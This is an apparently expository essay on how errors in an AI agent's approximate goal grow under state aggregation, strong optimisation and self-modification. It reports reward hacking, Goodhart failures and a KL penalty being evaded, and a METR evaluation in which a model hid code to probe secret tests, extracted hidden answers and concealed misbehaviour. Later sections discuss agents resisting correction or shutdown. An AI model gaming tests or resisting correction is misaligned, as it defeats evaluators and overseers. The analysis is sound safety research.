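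*Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) gives an example in which an agent can lose this much, so the proofs are not too cautious. The agent is in a costly room, where staying costs 1 per step. It can move at no cost to a free room, where it will never pay again. Its model groups the free room with many rooms that charge 0.01 once and then lead to the free room. It groups the costly room with many rooms that pay out 0.01 once and then lead to the costly room. Within each group, the best achievable totals differ by only 0.01.

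If the model gives every room in a group equal weight, the first group seems to bring a loss of 0.01 at every step for ever, which adds up to 1. The second seems to bring a gain of 0.01 at every step, which also adds up to 1. The agent concludes that moving would leave it about 2 worse off in the long run, so it accepts a loss of 1 to stay. The same choice recurs at every step, and the agent loses 100 in total.

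It isn't safe to merge states just because the same action is best in both, either. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives a counterexample with two states and two actions. For illustration, suppose action α gives a reward of 0.2 in the first state and 1 in the second, while β gives 0.1 and 0.9. An agent that cares only about its next reward should always choose α. But α always leads to the first state, while β leads to each state half the time. In a model that merges the states, α therefore appears to yield 0.2 on average and β 0.5, so the agent chooses β. Similar examples exist for agents that also care about later rewards.

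An agent can also have uniform categories and attach them to the wrong things. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes two states that never change, each in its own category. The model gives each category the cost of the state in the other. Nothing varies within either category, so the measured error is zero, but both values are wrong. The paper's bound requires a condition that rules this case out. A diamond maximiser that had swapped its categories for diamond and glass would have the same problem.

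### Keeping only the distinctions that affect value

Unlike abstraction error, bisimulation metrics compare states by their rewards as well as by where they lead. A standard version defines the distance between states s and t as

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Big[\, |R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid t,a)\big) \Big]$$

R is the reward and P gives the probabilities of the next state. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one state's next-state probabilities into the other's. The best total rewards achievable from two states never differ by more than the distance d between them.

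A model built only for prediction can merge the sealed vault holding diamond with the one holding glass. If diamond earns 1 per step and glass earns 0, the distance d between them is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99, the largest possible distance. The agent would therefore keep the two states apart even though it can't see which one it is in.

*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives tighter bounds on the error from merging states. In one bound, the multiplier on the metric's measure of error falls to 2 from 2(2 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 598 at γ = 0.99, although the old and new metrics measure that error differently. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) proposes an algorithm that splits some regions and merges others as it learns, to reduce the estimated loss. This uses the agent's limited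 memory where coarse categories would lose the most value.

Value equivalence applies a similar idea to whole models. Two models are value-equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they always agree on the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, even if they disagree about everything else. Suppose one model predicts that a mine will yield either 4 or 8 tonnes with equal probability, and another predicts exactly 6. The models are equivalent for an agent that counts tonnes. An agent that scores d tonnes as d/(d + 6) values the first prediction at about 0.49 and the second at 0.5, so it needs to distinguish between them.

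An agent can need far fewer utilities than there are possible states of the world. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a robot that describes the world with 50 yes-or-no propositions, which allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. If the robot cares about only 20 of the propositions, it needs about a million utilities. If the value of each of those 20 is also independent of the others, it needs just 40.

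These methods keep the distinctions that affect the reward the agent uses. If that reward is the cheap assay, the agent could find that diamond and the lookalike are at distance zero and merge them. It then couldn't incorporate the geologist's warning. An agent that expects corrections to Û therefore has a reason to keep some distinctions that don't yet affect its choices, although this takes more memory.

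### What competence at many goals requires

An agent that has to achieve many different goals can't discard as much. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such an agent's choices must contain an accurate model of its environment. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching several states in a set order, and chooses actions. They assume that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every goal with up to n steps of this kind. Anyone who can see how it responds to different goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition between states with an error of at most

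$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. For example, one could ask it to drill 100 times and strike diamond either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. If its choice switches as we vary the threshold of 30, we can estimate from the switching point how likely it thinks each strike is.

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a transition probability of 0.5 must be recoverable to within about 0.075. For a transition probability of 0.001, the error can be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself. A generally competent agent may therefore know very little about rare events. If an agent is competent only at goals about the next step, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

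The theorem makes it harder to believe that a capable general agent could work without a model of the world. In experiments, Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that fell well short of the competence the theorem assumes. But the theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, and that the theorist provides the list of states used to define goals. If "diamond in the vault" is on the list, the agent always knows whether the diamond is there. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that has to infer what is in a sealed vault, or show which part of the agent's model corresponds to diamond. It also concerns agents that accept any goal they receive, so their competence doesn't show which goal they would pursue on their own.

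### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar states

The main objection to the loss bounds is that they require uniform error, a limit on the error in every state. Learning usually controls average error on the states in the training data. Suppose that one training batch in a thousand is the lookalike, which Û overrates by 10 tonnes, and that Û is exact for everything else. The average error is 0.01 tonnes, but the uniform error is 10. If the agent then adopts a plan in which half of the batches are lookalike, its average error rises to 5 tonnes, 500 times what it was in training. (Choosing the plan with the highest score makes such a shift more likely.)

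We can convert a bound on the average error into a bound on the error in every state, but the result is very weak. With a million equally weighted states, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 allows one state to be wrong by 10. *Performance Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration* avoids this conversion by using average errors directly, but its bounds include a concentration coefficient that depends on how far the agent's future states can differ from the training distribution. If the agent's plans can't make any state much more common than it was in the data, a small average error is nearly good enough. In the lookalike example, though, one kind of batch became 500 times more common.

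A better reply is that the agent doesn't need accuracy everywhere. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) gives a bound on how much the agent loses by following its own policy instead of any other. The loss is at most the total amount by which the agent overrates its decisions along its own path, minus the same total along the other policy's path. Both totals are averages over the states that each policy visits, so errors in states that neither policy reaches don't count. For plans A and B, the bound is 10 − (−1), or 11 tonnes, and the actual loss is 8.

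Van Roy also shows that an agent with merged states can do much better if it weights states by how often its own policy visits them. The agent in the costly room spends nearly all its time in the two main rooms, so the other rooms hardly affect its estimates and it moves to the free room. When the best totals within a group differ by up to 0.01, the limit on the agent's average loss falls from 198 to about 1. But the policy and the weights depend on each other. Sometimes no policy is consistent with the weights it produces, and Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find one that is. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) later presented a learning algorithm for tasks of fixed length. Its eventual loss per step is proportional to ε, while the guaranteed limits for most earlier algorithms also grew with the length of the task.

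These results largely answer the objection for an agent that observes its true reward. As it acts, it collects data about the states its own plans lead to, so its errors there should shrink, and it can learn about the alternatives through some exploration. An agent that sees only the assay score doesn't get this benefit, because it could make the lookalike for a year and find that every batch scored as expected.

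Such an agent needs some accurate measurements of U, and the results suggest where to make them. Testing more of the old training batches would mostly confirm that ordinary diamonds are real. If half the batches under the new plan are lookalikes, testing ten random ones atom by atom would have a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one.

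## Whether strong optimisation magnifies approximation error

So far the diamond maximiser has mostly chosen between two plans. An agent that compares a thousand plans has a thousand chances to find one that Û badly overrates, and choosing the plan with the highest score favours overrated plans as well as good ones. Some researchers conclude that an approximation can work well in ordinary use and fail once an agent searches hard enough. Others point out that searching harder often still leads to better plans. The result depends on how the errors are distributed.

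### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be 0.85 too high on average. With 30 options, it will be about 2 too high, according to the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

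The effect is weaker when some options really are better than others, though not as weak as the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects a mistake in the original simulation. If the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed. The chooser still picks the best option 73% of the time.

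Now let the true values vary too. Suppose that a plan's true value U and its error X are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent sees only the score, Û = U + X. Since value and error vary equally, on average half of any high score is error:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \hat{U}] = \frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,\hat{U} = \frac{\hat{U}}{2}$$

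The most valuable of 1,000 plans is worth about 3.2 on average. Scores are √2 times as spread out as values, so the highest score is about 4.6, and the plan with that score is worth about 2.3.

| Plans compared | Score of the chosen plan | Its true value | Value of the truly best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Searching harder magnifies the error here. The agent overrates its chosen plan by 1.1 when it compares ten plans and by 3.4 when it compares a million, and the chosen plan also falls further short of the best one available. (If Û had a uniform error bound, the overestimate could never exceed it.) But the chosen plan keeps getting better, and its true value is always about 71% of the best plan's. An agent with errors like these should compare as many plans as it can.

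### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting each estimate by combining it with a prior over the true values. In the example above, the agent would halve every score. It would then expect a value of 2.3 from the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, and on average it would be right. It would still choose the same plan, because halving all the scores doesn't change their order.

The correction can change the choice if some scores are more reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box gives its exact contents, 50 coins. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two throws of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. The nine labels average 48.6 and vary about as much as the dice alone would cause, so a careful agent would have little reason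 to think that any of these boxes holds more than the others. It should guess that the box marked 60 holds about 49 coins, and take the first box instead. This is a simple form of hierarchical analysis, in which the estimates themselves help to determine the prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post about the history of the idea, notes that Smith and Winkler used the same approach.

Other commenters asked how an agent would know which prior to use. The agent also has to know what kinds of error it makes. Suppose one plan in a thousand produces the lookalike stone, which adds 10 points to the plan's score, and the agent doesn't know this. If it compares 100 plans, it probably won't include a lookalike plan, and its choice is worth about 1.6 on average. If it compares 1,000, it has a 63% chance of including at least one, which will almost certainly get the highest score, so the average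 value of its choice drops to about 1.0. Halving the scores doesn't help, because the agent then expects about 5 from a plan that is worth little more than 0.

An agent that knew about lookalikes would do much better. An ordinary plan has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of scoring 10, so the agent would treat a score that high as nearly conclusive evidence of a lookalike and choose the best of the remaining plans. The Bayesian correction therefore works if the agent's hypotheses include the errors it makes. The geologist's warning would help by adding a hypothesis that the agent lacked.

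### Goodhart's law

People often sum up these problems with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of the law in 2018. The optimiser's curse is the regressional version, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. In the extremal version, the highest scores come from situations unlike those in which the measure proved reliable. For example, an assay that works on stone from ordinary mines may fail on stone from a factory designed to maximise the assay's readings.

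The causal version arises when the agent changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to indicate. For example, diamond mines tend to have armed guards, but hiring guards doesn't produce diamonds. In the adversarial version, someone else exploits the measure. If a supplier knows that the agent buys whatever passes the assay, the supplier can treat cheap glass so that it passes. The normal model in the first table covers only the regressional version, so its reassuring result doesn't extend to the other three.

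### Errors with heavy tails

A plan could score 10 because it is very good, because Û greatly overestimates its value, or because of some combination of the two. When value and error are both normal, the most likely combination is a value of 5 and an error of 5. This even split changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

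Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The probability of an error above 10 is then one in a thousand, while the probability of a value and an error both above 5 is less than one in 400 million. Nearly every plan that scores 10 is therefore an ordinary plan with a huge error. The table gives the average true value of the plans that pass increasingly strict thresholds, compared with an average of 0 for a random plan.

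| Plans that pass | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring tenth | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Best-scoring thousandth | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Best-scoring millionth | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection works slightly better than with the normal error, but strict selection loses almost all that mild selection gained. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the plans that pass end up no better on average than plans chosen at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average value of the plans that pass rises without limit.

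They also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often penalise an AI system for behaving differently from an earlier version of itself, with the difference measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the error in the score is heavy-tailed, the system can behave as before nearly all the time and very occasionally do something whose score is far too high. Its expected score can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero.

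Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are networks that learn from human judgements to score the output of other AI systems. Most of the scores they sampled were roughly normally distributed, though one set was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but rare errors are hard to find by sampling, and light tails guarantee a good result only if the error is independent of the true value.

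Their counterexample shows how much independence matters. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exactly right for any plan worth less than −1 or more than 1. For plans in between, it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is zero on average at every level of true value, and its tail is light. But an accurately scored plan must be ten standard deviations above average to score 10, while a mediocre plan needs an error of only about five standard deviations. Strict selection therefore yields mediocre plans, and an agent could do better by accepting a lower score.

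### Goals with parts left out

A proxy can also fail without any random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum, because the robot can always convert any remaining amount into attributes the proxy includes.

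One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Its proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If it takes resources equally from diversity and well-being, it first reaches 5 units of all four attributes, for a total of 20, the highest possible. It then continues to about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1.

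The loss in this version is modest, because I have not let any attribute fall below zero.

The theorem on unlimited losses applies when some omitted attribute can keep falling, and when moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure the second condition. When both conditions hold, optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually makes the person worse off, with no limit on the loss.

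Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe when an incomplete proxy is safe. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, any gain on the proxy is a real gain. Otherwise, the proxy should contain the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and the robot should waste nothing and make only small changes before the person revises the proxy. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to count at first because they are scarce, but only until all four attributes reach 5.

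Even a complete proxy can fail because of one small error that the agent can exploit repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxies that give a little reward for reaching a useful intermediate state. Suppose the real goal is worth 100, but reaching it sends the agent back to a starting area for about 1,000 steps. The intermediate state is worth nothing, but the proxy gives it 5 points per step. An agent that pursues the real goal averages about 0.1 points per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state averages 5 and never reaches the goal. Its behaviour resembles that of the agents that collected keys instead of opening chests, but this agent is maximising its proxy correctly.

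### Proxies that are safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies would be safe however an agent optimised them. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply decides which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that counts all three rooms equally is safe if they are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other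 two rooms together.

These proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. With the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, cleaning the attic for certain scores 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain, and the attic with a probability of 0.9, scores only 0.9 but is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value. For any finite set of policies, some less trivial unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward exist.

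Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is demanding. A single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no agent would ever choose between them. The normal model in the first table is hackable too, although its agent gains from every increase in search. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing policy. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), that paper defines such a proxy as hackable only if optimising it yields less true reward than the existing policy. This definition seems closer to what designers want to know, but whether a proxy is hackable now depends on the policy the agent starts from.

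Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a very capable agent does much worse than its starting point. An untrained robot would probably fall over and do little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the world into something that nobody wanted. In their model, the proxy r̂ has to contain a minimum amount of information about the true reward r\* to prevent this:

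$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \geq \frac{1}{p}\, D_{KL}(v \,\|\, w)$$

Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, v is the lowest acceptable value, and w is roughly the value of optimising an arbitrary goal. The divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w. If v is 0.5, w is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which isn't prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because they think acceptable outcomes are so rare that specifying one could take terabytes.

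The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a learner that discovers one outcome is terrible can infer nothing about similar ones. An extension of the theorem covers groups of outcomes that share a reward, but it still assumes that the groups are independent of each other. People's preferences have much more structure than this, and a learner could use it to manage with less information. The theorem is a strong argument against proxies that generalise badly, but is less informative about those that generalise well.

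### Experiments with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimisation increases. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, whose judgements would have been too expensive. This model labelled which of two answers was better, and they trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. Finally, they scored the results with the gold model.

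Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and the optimised answers. The gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and the amount of training data. Both curves rise and then fall. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. It returns to zero at d = 5, or about 200 billion answers. With independent normal errors, gold reward would keep rising roughly in proportion to d, so β would be close to zero. The fall therefore suggests a problem beyond the optimiser's curse. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in their own samples, so they suggest that the proxies' errors depended on the true reward.

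The experiment is several years old, and its gold model was only a stand-in for human judgement. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). The reinforcement learning curve fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the exact shape of the decline remains uncertain.

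Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examined how the amount of training data affects the peak, a question the original experiment had not settled. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose from up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. The highest gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This fitted much better than M or √M. Log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels contained errors.

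Growth of this kind is very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by only about 40%. In their theoretical model, the gain from optimisation is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted divergence from the original policy, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation can't raise this limit without more data.

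Their proof also clarifies why reward sometimes falls instead of levelling off. It uses a proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data. With such a proxy, the expected score of any policy based on the data equals its expected true reward, so optimising harder can't make the agent worse off on average. A fall therefore indicates that the proxy's scores were not correct expectations. The Bayesian correction also requires correct expectations, and a trained network may not produce them for unusual answers.

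The experiments use the gold model to find the peak. An agent with only the proxy sees the proxy score keep rising and has no direct way to tell when it has passed the peak.

### When the score and the task come apart

A more recent example comes from METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On the software tasks used for this estimate, the model sometimes raised its score by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

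| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each case. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts, for example, left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

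This shows that a capable system can get a high score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. It doesn't show what the model values. The model might have been pursuing the score, or it might have misjudged which methods were acceptable. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. But METR also observed the model concealing misbehaviour, which makes it less likely that an innocent misunderstanding explains all of the cheating. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. That fits the view that more capable optimisers find more flaws, but the models differed in many ways besides capability, so it is weak evidence for a general trend.

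### Errors too rare to find by testing

Strong search is safest when an agent's errors have a uniform bound that is small compared with the differences between plans, or when its scores are correct expectations. If errors are independent and have light tails, stronger search keeps finding better plans, though it will fall short of the best one. Strong search is dangerous when extreme errors are more common than extreme value, when high scores require sacrificing something the proxy omits, or when the agent can reach situations where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. In these cases, a moderate search may do better than either a weak or a strong one.

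The two sides therefore disagree mainly about errors that ordinary tests rarely reveal. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the assay. If designers check 1,000 random plans, they have a 99% chance of finding no such plan, and Û will look excellent. An agent that compares a million plans will find about ten that exploit the flaw and rank them near the top. Checking more random plans helps, but the designers would need to check about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. Checking the highest-scoring plans would take much less work, provided that somebody can recognise the flaw.

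## Whether error grows when an agent revises itself

An agent that runs for long enough may rewrite its own code, retrain itself or build a successor. Every later decision then depends on the new version. If Û starts out slightly wrong, it could stay slightly wrong through these revisions or move further from U each time.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, including protecting their utility functions, unless their designers counteract them. Suppose someone offers to make a chess-playing robot value draughts as well. The robot would refuse because it judges the offer by its current goal, and it would play less chess if it also played draughts. A diamond maximiser would refuse to start valuing rubies for the same reason.

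In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro describes three exceptions. An agent might have a strange goal about its own utility function. It might add a taste for revenge that others can see, to deter them from harming it. Or, if its utility function takes up a lot of storage, it might delete the parts it doesn't expect to use. Omohundro thinks this last case is unlikely, but it seems more likely for an agent with little memory. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that an agent might accept a changed goal to avoid something worse, such as being shut down.

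He also warns that if an agent subtly changes its goals by mistake, it may behave badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects agents to study themselves closely before changing anything. A bounded agent can only study itself so much, so it may fail to keep a goal even if it wants to.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument for goal preservation into a theorem. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it values the future.

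An agent that scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then has a reason to switch to one that gives higher scores. For example, a chess program might find a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. It would then do so and have no reason to win at chess. A second kind of agent scores the future with its current utility function but doesn't realise that changing itself will change its later actions. It is indifferent between all changes to itself and may damage itself by accident.

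A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and also foresees how its modified self would act. If its first policy, π₁, is the best possible by this standard, then

$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

Here h is any history the agent reaches, πₜ is its policy at step t, and Q₁ is an action's expected value under the original utility function. Later versions can have different code, but they act just as well as the first would have. Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

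Under the theorem, an agent preserves whichever utility function it has, which may not be U. An agent whose goal is the score on the cheap assay will resist designers who try to give it a better goal, while one that treats the assay as evidence would still welcome a better test. Everitt and colleagues count resistance to correction as a drawback of realistic agents. They also note that if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning.

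### Four kinds of imperfection

Everitt and colleagues' agent always chooses the best action, which a bounded agent can't do. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model to examine four ways an agent can fall short of this. They asked how much value the agent could lose from step t onwards, counting step t at full weight. The table gives the limits on this loss for γ = 0.99, where the largest possible total is again 100.

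| Imperfection | Meaning of ε | Limit on the loss | Limit when ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong utility function | Largest error in the utility of one step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | Largest error in the probability of what the agent observes next | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 at any step |
| Imperfect choice of actions | Largest shortfall in total value, seen from the first step | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, reaching 100 after about 917 steps |

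The fourth imperfection is a discount factor that is too low. An agent with γ = 0.99 slightly prefers full reward for 69 steps and none afterwards over no reward for 69 steps and full reward forever after. If the correct factor is 0.999, the first option is worth about 67 and the second about 933, so the agent loses about 867 out of a possible 1,000. This loss doesn't grow with further revisions either.

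A limit that stays the same can still be very high. In Tětek and colleagues' example of wrong beliefs, the agent earns 1 per step until something goes wrong, and nothing after that. One action never goes wrong and another goes wrong 2% of the time, but the agent thinks both go wrong 1% of the time. It may therefore choose the risky action at every step, which loses about 66 of the possible 100.

With imperfect choice, the limit on the loss grows about tenfold every 229 steps. It is 0.1 at step 230, 1 at step 459 and 10 at step 688. In the worst case, the agent acts perfectly for 917 steps and then never does anything useful again. The agent can accept such a plan because, from the first step, a loss of 100 that far in the future has a weight of about 0.0001, which keeps the plan within 0.01 of the best possible total.

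The agent with a slightly wrong utility function can't drift like this because it chooses perfectly according to that function, Û. It foresees that a useless successor would score badly on Û, and it rejects any successor that would score even slightly worse. Each successor therefore does as well on Û as the first version would have, and because Û never changes, the distance between Û and U doesn't either. An imperfect chooser can drift because its first version, which would do well if it were in charge at any step, is in charge only at the start, and its successors need not be as good.

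The two values of ε measure different things, so the comparison in the table makes the imperfect chooser look better than it should at first. If its initial shortfall were instead 2, the same as the loss from the wrong utility function, the limit would reach 100 after about 390 steps. An agent could have all four imperfections, and then the limits add up and the total can still grow.

Tětek and colleagues point out that this decline doesn't matter to someone who really does care 100 times less about what happens 458 steps from now. It matters if designers discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Heavier discounting makes planning easier but also speeds up the decline. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss can reach its maximum of 10 after about 67 steps.

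The growing limit is also an average over possible outcomes, so an unlucky agent can do much worse much sooner. If γ = 0.99 and one possible first observation has a probability of 0.0001, an agent could choose a successor that fails completely after that observation. That choice adds less than 0.01 to the expected loss, but an agent that sees the observation loses nearly everything at once.

### What the worst case assumes

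The result shows what could happen to an agent that chooses imperfectly, not what usually would. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that its utility function neither rewards nor punishes such changes, and that nobody outside can correct it. In their worst case, the agent goes wrong only after step 917, so an operator who reinstalled the first version every 500 steps would prevent the loss entirely.

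They also keep the agent separate from its environment, except for special actions that change its policy. An agent that is part of the world might change itself by influencing its operators or damaging its hardware, and it may be unclear which of its actions count as self-modification. The assumption of unlimited self-modification is therefore less extreme than it sounds, since even an agent with limited means might achieve almost any change given enough time.

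Real errors may do less damage than the worst possible ones. Tětek and colleagues tested this for errors of knowledge by making the errors random. In their example, the expected loss with a randomly wrong utility function is 0.5 instead of 2, so random errors do less damage but still cause some loss. They leave the same analysis for imperfect choice to future work, and they don't model an agent that knows how unreliable its choices are. Such an agent might be more reluctant to change itself, but it could also misjudge how reluctant to be.

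### Approximating an approximation

In Tětek and colleagues' setting, an agent with the wrong utility function has no reason to replace it. But a bounded agent might replace its utility function to save memory or to fit its goal to a new model of the world. The argument below extends their setting and is not one of their results.

Suppose each revision produces a new approximate goal that differs from the one before by at most ε in every state. The agent makes Û₁ from U, Û₂ from Û₁, and so on. After n revisions, the errors can add up:

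$$|\hat{U}_n - U| \leq |\hat{U}_n - \hat{U}_{n-1}| + \cdots + |\hat{U}_1 - U| \leq n\epsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, the utility error could reach 0.5 after 50 revisions. At γ = 0.99, the loss from an error of that size is at most 100, which is all of the possible value. If the agent instead makes each new version from U, the error never exceeds 0.01 and the loss is at most 2.

For example, the diamond maximiser's first test might accept stone only if at least 99% of its carbon atoms have the right bonds. To save time, the maximiser lowers this threshold by one percentage point with each new version of the test. Each version hardly differs from the last, but the fiftieth accepts stone in which only half the atoms have the right bonds.

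Errors from different revisions can partly cancel. If each revision were equally likely to raise or lower a state's value by 0.01, the typical error after 50 revisions would be about 0.07. Errors are less likely to cancel when the agent makes its revisions for the same reason, such as saving time. An agent might also copy its goal more accurately as it becomes more capable. If each revision introduced half as much error as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first revision's error.

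A perfectly rational agent that preserves its goal would not make this series of revisions, because it would judge the fiftieth version by U and foresee the loss. A bounded agent may look only one revision ahead. It then judges each change by its current version of the goal, and may accept a small loss each time in exchange for faster computation.

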